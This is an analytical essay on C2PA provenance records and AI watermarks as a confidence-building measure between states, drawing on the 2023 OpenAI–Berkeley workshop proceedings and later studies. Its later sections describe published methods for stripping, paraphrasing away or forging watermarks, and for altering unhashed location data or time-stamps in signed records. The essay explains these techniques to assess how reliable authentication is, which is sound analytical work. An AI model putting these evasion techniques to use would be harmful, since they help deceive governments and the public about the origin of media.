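# Content provenance and watermarking as a confidence-building measure between states: the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop proposal

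## What did the 2023 workshop propose, and how was marking media meant to prevent escalation?

Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it has changed since. A watermark is a signal placed in the media itself, usually imperceptible, that a detector with the right key can find. Most debate about the two techniques concerns whether ordinary viewers can tell an AI-generated picture from a photograph. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed that companies and governments mark their media so that states would misread one another less often in a crisis, and a misreading would less often lead to fighting.

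The proposal comes from *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The 23 named authors worked at Berkeley, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face (a company that hosts openly available AI models), and at four policy institutes. None listed a government or an institution in Russia or China as an affiliation, though some participants chose to stay anonymous. OpenAI published the text on 1 August 2023 with a note from Shoker and colleagues that its claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation, so the document does not commit anyone, including OpenAI, to its proposals.

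### The Cold War model

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, often voluntary, that states take to reduce misunderstanding, prevent escalation and build trust. It can be a formal agreement or an informal habit, and a state can take it alone.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how much depended on quick contact between leaders. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline, a telegraph circuit from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Kennedy (1963) said that it would help reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the United States used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Under the memorandum's annex, each terminal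 had encoding equipment and the two governments delivered the keying tapes through their embassies, so a message that decoded properly had come from someone who held the right tapes. This bears on marking media because it partly answered, for text on one closed line, the question of origin that the 2023 workshop raised about publicly circulating pictures and sound.

The other example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. A large military exercise can look like preparation for an attack, so 35 states voluntarily agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of any exercise in Europe with more than 25,000 troops. Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel writing for the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki talks, says that states applied the measures in a limited and selective way for more than a decade. They announced 72 large exercises between 1975 and 1986, and foreign observers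 attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions. In 1986, as relations improved, the states lengthened the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and, for the first time, gave one another the right to inspect on the ground when they doubted an announcement.

Shoker and colleagues thought this looseness suited AI, because a non-binding measure takes little effort to negotiate, can start small, and is easy to revise as the technology changes. They also saw that a non-binding channel, such as a hotline, helps only if both sides want to use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

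The workshop proposed six kinds of measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. These were content provenance and watermarks, crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published model documentation, joint testing and simulation exercises, and shared safety datasets and evaluations.

### From a doubtful recording to a wrong decision

The proceedings spread the case for marking media across different sections, so a reader has to piece together the chain of causes. No state fully knows what its rivals can do or what they intend. During a crisis, a recording appears that may be a convincing fake, or a genuine recording that people have learned to doubt. A government that misjudges it forms a false belief about what happened, or about who ordered it, and acts on that belief. The rival knows that it did nothing of the kind, so it sees the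 action as unprovoked and responds in turn. A reliable mark would help early in this sequence, while the government is still deciding whether to believe the recording.

The link between misperception and war has more historical support than the link between forged media and misperception. Shoker and colleagues assign misperception a prominent role in both world wars and several later conflicts, but they cite no war that a forged recording started. Their account of the authenticity problem is also mostly about the public. They worry that "truth decay", the public's growing distrust of what political leaders and experts report, complicates reporting on a crisis. They do not explain how this distrust would cause an error inside a government that has its own intelligence services.

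The proceedings also discuss misperception about who authorised a decision. Marking media addresses only part of this problem, the cases where the order itself is fake. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after the ship's Aegis combat system had at first identified the plane as a military aircraft. An outside observer of such an event may not know whether a person or a machine caused it. A watermark would not have helped, because nobody had forged anything. For cases like this, the workshop participants looked to hotlines.

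The workshop paper's main example was a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine that circulated on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. In the video, which lasted about a minute, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. According to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), hackers placed it on the website of the television station Ukraine 24 and ran a matching message across the station's live news ticker. The fake was poor, and viewers noticed that the accent was wrong and the head looked unnatural. Ukrainian officials had been warning of such videos for weeks, Zelenskyy answered on his Telegram channel, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took the video down, though it continued to spread on Russian social media. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness credited the early warning and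 the quick reply with slowing the video's spread in the West. The forgers had no reason to mark their work, so marking could have helped only if viewers had already expected a mark on every genuine address by the president and had noticed that this one lacked it.

The episode also shows how a fake can make people doubt genuine recordings. Gregory spoke of the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing a real recording as fake and leaving others to prove otherwise. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, expected some viewers to doubt Zelenskyy's next real appearance.

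A picture that spread on 22 May 2023 came closer to a military false alarm. It showed black smoke beside a building that the accounts posting it said was the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2023) reported that experts thought AI had probably generated it, and that the Pentagon's police force and the local fire department denied there had been any explosion. The S&P 500 share index dipped by 0.3%, and West Hawaii Today (2023) reported that a Russian state news agency had repeated the claim in a tweet that it later deleted. Shoker and colleagues mention the picture only as an entry in a public database of AI incidents and do not use it to argue for watermarks. The incident supports the first half of their chain but not the second, because the alarm was over before it could lead to anything.

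The proceedings rely on *On the Horizon* (Horvitz, 2022) for what might come next. In it, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, described two kinds of deepfake he expected to see. An interactive deepfake impersonates someone in live conversation. Horvitz imagined one joining a video call briefly to agree to a proposal, or convincing a public that a dead leader was alive and in command. A compositional deepfake is a series of fakes, some of them backdated, placed between real events to form what he called a "synthetic history". He thought citizens and government leaders could find such a history a more persuasive explanation of events than the truth. His closest real precedent, which involved no deepfake, was a false claim about American-funded biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The claim had been on YouTube, little noticed, since November 2021, and on the day of the invasion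 ten Russian-controlled or Russian-influenced news sites cited it together as something already known.

Horvitz also pointed out that some operations need to deceive for only a short time. An attacker could cut power or communications so that nobody could check a fake until it had achieved its purpose. This is probably the best argument for marks in a crisis, since forensic analysis that takes a week is no use to a government that has to decide within an hour. But such marks would be hard to build, because people would have to be able to check them immediately, even during an attack.

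### Four claims for marking, and three doubts

The short section on provenance and watermarking contains four claims, some more relevant to relations between states than others. The most general is that marks reduce misperception by supporting norms on the use of generated content during international crises. The proceedings contain no draft of such a norm, but it might be a promise not to publish generated footage of military events, or a promise to label it. Either promise would do more than the mark itself to reduce misperception, and the mark would make the promise easier to keep and to check.

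Shoker and colleagues also write that if marks withstand tampering, states can use AI-generated products more confidently because they can trace them to their source. They warn elsewhere that a model summarising intelligence may introduce errors that officers under pressure fail to notice. Marks would show analysts which paragraphs came from a model, so they would know to check them. This mostly benefits the state using the marks, and a rival gains only indirectly, by facing a better-informed opponent.

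The proposal's most ambitious claim is that a watermark lets others identify which AI model produced a piece of content and "who was responsible for deploying it". Neither fact identifies the user, which is what a government most wants to know in a crisis. If Moscow found the watermark of an American company's image generator in a fake photograph, it would know which product made the picture, but not whether the user was an American official, a Russian teenager or a third state trying to cause trouble.

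Finally, the authors claim that marks help states verify whether other parties' AI systems follow agreed guidelines or restrictions. This is the use of marking closest to the inspections of 1986. If two governments had promised not to release generated footage, a watermark in a video from one of them would be evidence of a breach. But a government that meant to cheat would choose a generator that leaves no mark, so a missing watermark would prove nothing, and checks would catch careless breaches more easily than deliberate ones.

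All four claims depend on how well the techniques hold up, and Shoker and colleagues concede that watermarks are not tamper-proof. A month later, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) added in a summary, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, that the methods remained focused on images and that all six measures still needed an implementation plan, with timelines and a clear division of work between public and private bodies.

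The proceedings also give three reasons why companies and states might not adopt marks. Small developers may lack the money to build them in, so the proceedings recommend open standards and freely available detection tools. Developers may also fear that watermarks on images will drive customers away. The proceedings offer no remedy for this, but cite a Vox Media survey in which 78% of American adults wanted clear disclosure of AI-generated media. The third reason is political and much harder to address, and open standards will not remove it. States often prefer a technology because others cannot trace its use to them, and they exploit doubt about what counts as escalation to stay below the threshold of war. Generated media suit that purpose well, so the governments most likely to put out a dangerous fake have the least reason to mark it.

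Since not all developers will apply marks, Shoker and colleagues write that states can commit "even unilaterally" to using them in diplomatic and security activities. A foreign ministry could attach a signed record of origin to every statement, photograph and video it releases, for instance in the open standard published by C2PA, an industry coalition. Other governments could then recognise that ministry's genuine output, even if no one else marked theirs. This fits the definition of a CBM, which allows for one state acting alone, and it avoids the problem of deniability because it does not require forgers to cooperate. Marking would serve to authenticate real media rather than expose fakes. However, the commitment covers only what a state openly issues. A leaked phone call, a soldier's video or a stranger's photograph of smoke over a ministry would carry no such record, and material of that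 kind is what tends to cause alarm in the first hours of a crisis.

### The premise in later conflicts

The workshop took place when deepfakes in war were few and mostly bad. The fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025 showed how quickly their reach had grown. The introduction to *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), which refers to the fighting only as a conflict in the Middle East, says that AI-generated videos of missile strikes flooded social media and that the three most viral clips drew over 100 million views. When users asked Grok, the AI assistant on the platform X, whether the clips were real, it gave wrong answers, or contradictory ones about the same video. This is good evidence that false footage can now spread during a war between states faster than the public can check it, but weaker evidence that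 it can mislead governments. A military with radar and satellites can find out without X whether a missile has landed on its own territory, though a third country deciding how to react may have less information.

To study how people judge such material in Sudan's civil war, rather than in a conflict between states, Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, collected the most-liked comments under posts on X and coded each as trusting, distrusting, indifferent or irrelevant. One post, from March 2024, carried an AI-generated recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. The other post carried a denial by the politician Mubarak Ardol, who claimed in July 2023 that AI had produced a leaked recording of him. Investigators found the recording to be genuine. Of 105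 comments, 91.4% distrusted his denial.

The public appeared to reject both the fake recording and the false excuse. But only 10.3% of the reasons commenters gave under the al-Burhan recording concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who posted it. Some commenters believed the recording was real and defended what al-Burhan seemed to say in it. Mohamed concludes that political loyalty mattered more than skill at detection, and warns that a better fake, released more cleverly, might succeed. The sample is small and favours popular opinions, and "distrusting" covered disbelief in either a post's story or its recording, so the 82.1% doesn't measure how many people recognised a fake.

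The rumour about Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting al-Burhan's army, bears more directly on the workshop's argument. Early in the war, the army's supporters spread the story that he was dead and that new footage of him was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports of 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. The suspicion of a deepfake was enough to make a living commander seem dead to many people, the reverse of Horvitz's scenario, in which a deepfake made a dead commander seem alive. A signed record on Hemedti's videos would address this doubt, but only for viewers willing to accept a signature from his side, and Mohamed's findings suggest that many would first consider whether they trusted the signer.

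Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a civil war can lead to a confrontation between major powers more easily than it may seem. They count six outside states involved in Sudan, with Russian and American naval forces operating near each other, and they expect synthetic media to weaken the shared facts on which crisis communication depends. They offer a model of how escalation could happen, but no case in which fake media triggered it.

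None of these works set out to establish whether a fake has ever changed a government's decision, and none describes a case. The press reports on Zelenskyy and the Pentagon describe prompt official denials, Hashmi and colleagues give viewing figures, and Mohamed studied members of the public. The closest examples to a deceived state involve a state broadcaster or news agency. One is the Russian agency's deleted tweet. In the other, reported by Mohamed, Sudan's national television promoted an AI-generated recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians, which a member of the public had made and openly acknowledged as fake. Neither account establishes whether the officials behind those outlets believed the material was real.

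## What can a signed provenance record prove to another government?

A government that signed its own media, as the proceedings suggest it could, would probably use the open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2026) set out the format in version 2.3 of its specification, published in January, and version 2.4 followed in April.

Suppose two neighbouring states have exchanged fire across the river that forms their border. The defence ministry of one publishes a video in which its minister promises that his troops will not cross. The rival government can hold its own forces back if it believes the video, but it may prepare for an invasion if it suspects a forgery or thinks the minister recorded the message weeks ago. Its analysts have a few hours to judge the video from a copy of the file.

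### Inside a provenance record

C2PA relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the shortest version that C2PA allows. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel in one frame gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses two keys, a pair of large numbers generated by a computer. The ministry keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Signing a message requires the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid, which it is only for that message.

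The ministry's software would build the record in five steps:

1. It writes a series of statements about the video, which C2PA calls assertions. They might name the camera, the time and place of filming, and the edits, such as a cut at the start and added subtitles.
2. It computes a hash of the video and stores it as one more assertion.
3. It lists all the assertions in a summary called the claim, with a hash of each, so that nobody can later swap one for another.
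4. It signs the claim with the private key. It can also ask an outside service, which works like a notary, for a signed time-stamp.
5. It adds a certificate, in which an issuer confirms under its own signature who holds the key, and embeds the finished record in the video file.

The rival's checking software hashes the video it received and compares the result with the hash in the record. It then checks the signature on the claim and traces the signer's certificate back through its issuer, and any issuers above that one, looking for a name on its own list of trusted issuers. C2PA calls a record "valid" if the signature is good and nobody has changed the record since it was signed, and "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an issuer on the list.

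### Hard and soft bindings

The hash in step 2 is a hard binding. In its security document, C2PA calls soft bindings "less strict" because one record may match several files and one file may match several records. Shoker and colleagues cite that document and write that C2PA describes watermarks as a "soft" binding because they are easier to undermine than a hard one, but C2PA did not give that reason.

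In the current C2PA specification, a hard binding is computed from the bytes of a file, so it doesn't match any other file, even a compressed copy. A soft binding is computed from the picture or sound itself. It can be a fingerprint, which is a compact summary that near-identical copies share, or an invisible watermark that carries an identifier. It is used to find the right record for a copy that someone has resized, re-encoded or separated from its record. C2PA forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

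If the rival's analysts have the original file, they can use the hard binding to confirm that it matches the signed record. A soft binding can survive compression that breaks a hard binding, so analysts who have only a blurred copy from a messaging app could still use it to find the ministry's record, if the ministry stored that record in a searchable repository. They would then need to compare the copy with the original, since a match shows only that the two are closely related. Surviving compression also doesn't show how well a watermark resists an attacker who tries to remove or copy it.

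### A valid record

When every check succeeds, the rival learns that its copy matches the signed file, at least in the parts that the hash covers. It also learns whose certificate the signer used, which may not be the ministry's. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says in its guide *Trust lists* that issuers on C2PA's list certify products, such as cameras or editing programs, that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. If the ministry filmed with an ordinary signing camera, the rival would learn that a camera of that make had signed the video. To appear under its own name, the ministry would have to put its own signing system through the programme or use a certificate from outside the list.

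Even a signature in the ministry's name shows only who vouches for the video, not whether its contents are true. The minister may be lying, or the ministry may have generated the video because he is in hospital. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a record that attributes a picture to a human can pass every cryptographic check even if an AI model made the picture. The paper also cites joint guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies accept that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements.

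The rival does gain a promise that the ministry will find hard to disown. If troops cross the river the next morning, any government with the file can show that the ministry signed a promise that they would not. This is probably the record's greatest value as a confidence-building measure, since it makes lying riskier even though it cannot detect a lie.

The ministry could still claim that someone had stolen its key, and the claim might be true. A thief could sign anything in the ministry's name until the issuer revoked the certificate and checking software detected the revocation, which may not happen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. In its example, a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate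 in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Two governments using different tools could reach opposite conclusions about the same video, and each might suspect the other of bad faith.

The paper, co-written by someone at the US National Security Agency, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The same caution would surely apply to judging whether an invasion is coming.

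### An altered file

If someone inserts a false subtitle into the minister's video, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The rival learns that its copy differs from what the ministry signed, but not who changed it or why. The failed check gives the rival a reason to look for the original, but it isn't evidence of an attack, because a messaging app that recompressed the video would cause the same failure.

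A careful forger could avoid a failed check by removing the ministry's record, changing the video and signing a new record with his own key. The hash would match the altered video and the signature would be valid, so analysts would miss the forgery unless they also checked the signer's name.

Some changes to a signed file do not cause a failure, because C2PA lets signers leave parts of the file out of the hash to protect privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the location out of the hash, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in one of its pictures without setting off a warning. A checking tool then displayed the false location. This matters in a border clash, where the whole dispute may be about which side of a river someone filmed from.

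The same team could also replace the outside time-stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An adversary could then make a promise the minister gave before the fighting look as though it came afterwards. The ministry can close both gaps by putting the time and place in signed assertions, which nobody can change without being detected, but the rival then has to rely on the ministry's word for both. Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions and that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

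A check can also fail on an unaltered file. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA intends its time-stamps to prevent this by showing that the certificate was valid when the file was signed.

### A missing record

The rival's analysts may well first see the video on social media, probably without its provenance record. Most platforms remove the record when users upload a file, and screenshots and re-encoding also remove it. C2PA says its standard does not protect against the removal of a whole record.

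For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and found that the platforms commonly strip provenance signals.

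The same audit found that the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals. In a smaller test in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found labelling rates of 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half for YouTube and about a third for TikTok, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These rates don't show how many records survived. A platform can read a record, add a label and then delete the record, so another government would have to trust the label without a record to check. Platforms also miss records that are present. According to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a commentary on the March test by IPTC, the press industry's standards body, Pinterest recognised OpenAI's records but not Google's because the two companies used different versions of the standard.

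How strongly a missing record suggests forgery depends on how often genuine videos arrive with their records intact. For a rough calculation, suppose that a forger's video never carries the ministry's record, and that a share *p* of the ministry's genuine videos reach the rival with their records intact. A missing record is then 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video. If the ministry signs everything and the rival downloads the file from the ministry's own website, *p* might be 0.99, and a missing record would be 100 times as likely for a fake. If the copy came through platforms where one record in twenty survives (*p* = 0.05), the ratio would be about 1.05, and the analysts would learn almost nothing from a missing record.

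The record is most likely to survive when the rival downloads the file directly from the ministry's site, but it is least needed there because a secure web connection already confirms the source. The record still helps if hackers have broken into the site, as they did at the television station that carried the fake Zelenskyy video, so long as the ministry keeps its signing key on another machine.

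For footage from anyone else, *p* is close to zero. Signing is voluntary, and the first consumer camera to do it, Leica's M11-P, went on sale only in October 2023, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. As long as most genuine media is unsigned, a missing record proves nothing. But Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, that the absence of C2PA data can still lower trust in a file. An adversary could exploit this by stripping the record from the minister's real video and reposting the video as a suspected fake.

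### Privacy for people who film events

Some genuine footage will stay unsigned because a provenance record can endanger the person filming. A villager who films shelling may not want the file to carry the time, the place and her phone model, since either army could use them to find her. Kaye and Dixon point out that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, concedes that people could lose control of personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

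C2PA's first answer is that participation is voluntary. A signer may also use a pseudonym or remain anonymous, and C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* adds that since version 2.0 the assertions C2PA controls cannot include explicit personal identifiers. The standard also allows redaction, so a newsroom that makes a new version of the villager's video can delete assertions such as the location from the older record. The newsroom must note in the new record that something was removed and what kind of information it was, and it may not delete the edit history or the hard binding.

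Kaye and Dixon warn that the products people use could override these protections. Redaction also leaves the original on the villager's phone unchanged. The rival's analysts would have wanted every detail she removes for her safety, so privacy and proof conflict most over the witness footage that raises alarm early in a crisis.

### An unknown signer

Now suppose the minister's video arrives with its record intact, but the certificate leads to an issuer that the rival's software does not recognise. The record is valid but not trusted. The rival learns that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it, but not whether that holder was the ministry, because anyone can create a certificate with the ministry's name on it.

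C2PA's trust list is meant to settle such cases, at least between parties who accept the list. C2PA introduced it in January 2024, but until recently it was what C2PA (2025) calls an "internally maintained & unofficial list". The conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, now governs it, and C2PA froze the older interim list on 1 January 2026. An issuer can join if it meets C2PA's certificate policy. DigiCert (2025) and SSL.com, two American companies that sell certificates, both say they are members. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the vetting of products relies largely on what applicants report about themselves and that nobody examines their source code.

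Governments have no special role in C2PA. Golaszewski and colleagues stress that it "is not a government or international standard", and companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined them. A state-run issuer could presumably apply on the same terms as a company, but an industry group would decide whether to admit it. A government at odds with the United States might also doubt that an American issuer would keep certifying its ministries during a crisis.

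The rival does not have to accept C2PA's list. The specification advises makers of checking software to let users add issuers. It also allows a private "address book" of individual certificates that a user trusts because of a relationship outside the system. In peacetime, the ministry's embassy could hand its certificate to the rival government, much as the American and Soviet embassies delivered the keying tapes for the hotline. Shoker and colleagues did not propose this exchange, which would give the rival a reason to believe that the name on the record is really the ministry's. The two governments would also need to agree on how to report a stolen key and which checking software to use. Other states would need the certificate too to judge the video for themselves.

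## What can a watermark prove, and how easily is it lost or forged?

Unlike a provenance record, a watermark is part of the text, image or sound, so it is copied along with the content. The company that runs an AI generator can add one without the user's help, so a watermark might reveal something about material that no government openly issued.

Suppose that during the border clash an account on a messaging channel posts a written order for troops to cross the river and says it leaked from the defence ministry. The rival's analysts want to know whether a general wrote the order or someone produced it with a language model.

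### How a language model marks its text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark steers that random choice. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do it:

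1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to get a number.
2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list".
3. It raises the probability of the green tokens, and the model makes its choice.

The split changes with each token. Anyone with the key can later repeat the splits for a finished text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time, and a watermarked model will use them more often.

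Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID-Text, uses a different scheme. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a tournament. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to give every possible next token a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. It then draws some candidates from the model's own probabilities (eight in the paper's illustration) and pairs them off. The token with the higher score wins each pair, ties are broken at random, and the winners meet in another round under new scores until one token remains. A detector with the key averages the scores over the whole text. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), its Claude models use a version of this method.

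Shoker and colleagues wrote that watermarking embeds "low probability sequences of tokens" in a model's output. This is true of the whole pattern, which a writer without the key would very rarely produce, but misleading about the individual words. The crudest green-list method bans red tokens outright, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack", but the version above leaves a nearly certain word nearly certain. SynthID-Text picks only among words the model might have chosen anyway. In Anthropic's example, where a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", the key may determine whether Claude writes "overcast" or "grey" but will not make it write "nubilous".

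### How much text a detector needs

The green-list test asks how far the number of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues classed a text as watermarked when z passed 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. An agency that scanned a million unmarked messages at this threshold would get about 30 false alarms.

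Suppose the leaked order has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, and γ is 0.5. Chance would give 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2 and the test detects a watermark. If someone then rewrites the second half, the first half still has about 65 green tokens, but the new half is expected to have only 50, by chance. The expected total falls to 115 and z to about 2.1, which roughly one in 60 unmarked texts would reach.

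Scattered edits weaken the watermark more, because each changed token also changes the split for the token after it. If someone replaced a random half of the order's tokens, only about a quarter of the positions would keep both the original token and the original split, and the expected z would be about 1.1.

Short texts are hard to test even when nobody has edited them. A 25-token statement with 16 green tokens has almost the same share of green as the order, but its z is only 1.4, and about one in 12 unmarked texts would score as high. At 65% green, a text needs about 180 tokens to reach the threshold, far more than a one-sentence denial or ultimatum contains.

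These examples assume a fairly weak mark. In the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, marked texts of 200 tokens had 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z-score of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues report that detection of SynthID-Text also depends on the text's length and on how much choice the model has. Military orders are full of unit names, places and set phrases, so they would probably carry a weaker mark than an essay of the same length.

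### Marks in pictures and sound

Some image watermarks alter a finished picture slightly to hide a string of bits in it. Others shape the random noise that an image generator starts from. In both cases, a detector measures how closely a picture matches the hidden pattern. Meta's Pixel Seal watermark hides 256 bits. An unmarked picture matches about half of them by chance, so *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* counted a match of more than 75% as a detection.

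*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft assessment, rates watermarks in images, audio and video as more reliable than those in text. The 2023 workshop proceedings, which Jessica Young also co-wrote, warned that paraphrasing or image compression could remove a watermark, and that someone could forge one or add one to authentic content. Later tests strongly support most of these warnings, but ordinary compression has become less of a problem.

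### Paraphrased text

Researchers have measured how often a detector still finds a text watermark after a language model rewords the text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports detection rates of 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which concerns openly available models, reports 25% and 32% for two watermarks after one rewording, and 12% and 17% after three. In *VOW* (2026), the rate for the paper's own design fell below 10%, and no scheme in the comparison remained reliably detectable. These poor results are more credible because each paper proposes a new watermark.

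A careless forger might leave the watermark in the leaked order, but a careful one would remove it by rewording the text. A missing watermark therefore does little to show that the order is genuine.

Translation can also remove a watermark, even when no one means to deceive. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists it among the changes that can leave text without a detectable mark. A translation by Claude, however, carries a new mark, because Claude chose every word. If the rival's analysts received the order only in translation, a watermark might show only that an AI translated it, not whether the general wrote the original.

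### Forged marks and honest marks on genuine material

Between governments, forging a watermark may be more dangerous than removing one, because a forged mark gives analysts evidence for the wrong conclusion, while a missing mark only leaves them uncertain. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested two research watermarks for images, and the detectors accepted forged marks about 95% of the time for Tree-Ring and about 100% for Gaussian Shading. The researchers had set the detectors to flag only 1% of images without a watermark, but that rate doesn't account for deliberate forgery. These results may not carry over to commercial watermarks, but they show that analysts need to test a watermark's resistance to forgery separately before relying on it.

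*Reject and Report* (2026) warns that a forger could discredit an authentic photograph by making it appear AI-generated. If a villager photographed real shelling, the army responsible could circulate a copy with a forged AI watermark and invite other governments to check it. The army would then have what looked like technical proof for dismissing real evidence as fake, a tactic whose benefit is known as the liar's dividend. According to the paper, no existing defence both reliably rejects such forgeries and reports them as forgeries.

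Genuine material can also carry an AI watermark that nobody forged. Young and colleagues describe a real photograph that someone has changed trivially with an AI tool. A checker that looks only for the watermark may report the whole picture as AI-generated, and someone can use that report to dismiss the photograph. The Microsoft team recommends showing viewers which part of the picture changed and, where possible, the original beside it.

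Text watermarks have the same problem. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a ministry used Claude to translate its minister's speech, the genuine statement would carry an AI watermark. Officers may also draft real orders with a language model, so correctly detecting a watermark in the leaked order would not prove the order fake.

### Compressed images

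Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail, could remove some watermarks. In *Authenticated Contradictions*, the detector still found the Pixel Seal watermark in all 500 test pictures after compression, after cropping and resizing, and after a simulated screenshot.

None of these treatments was an attempt to defeat the watermark. Young and colleagues cite recent attacks that removed image and audio watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that watermarks are less reliable because people can often remove or alter them. A government can reasonably expect a good image watermark to survive being sent through a messaging app, but not a hostile intelligence service's attempt to remove it.

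### Whom a mark identifies

Current systems support only part of the proceedings' claim that a watermark identifies a model and its deployer. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text on its own services and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its key can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but the watermark carries no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation, and it does not name the business that offered Claude to that user.

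OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service, describes similar limits. The service looks for signed records in images and for SynthID watermarks in images and audio. A signed record can give the model and the time of generation, but a watermark result may omit both. OpenAI tells users not to infer an account or an individual creator from any result. It also treats "not detected" as inconclusive, because the file may have lost its mark, predate marking, or come from another company's model.

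A detected mark can point analysts to a provider. The provider might be able to search its records for the user, but a foreign government would have to request that search and trust the answer. Even the user's name would not prove which state was responsible, since an account holder in one country may be working for another.

Governments also have unequal access to the detectors. Anyone can check images and audio with OpenAI's web tool, but only approved organisations can check text. Anthropic offers its text detector privately to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers. A foreign defence ministry might not qualify, and if it did, it would rely on an American company's word during a crisis.

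### Checking compliance from outside

If two governments promised that their generators would watermark all their output, each would want to test the other's generators. One published method tests for a text watermark without the key. The tester asks a model to finish many similar sentences with one of four words, and varies the digits just before the choice. If a watermark key affects the choice, the same digits should favour the same word across different sentences.

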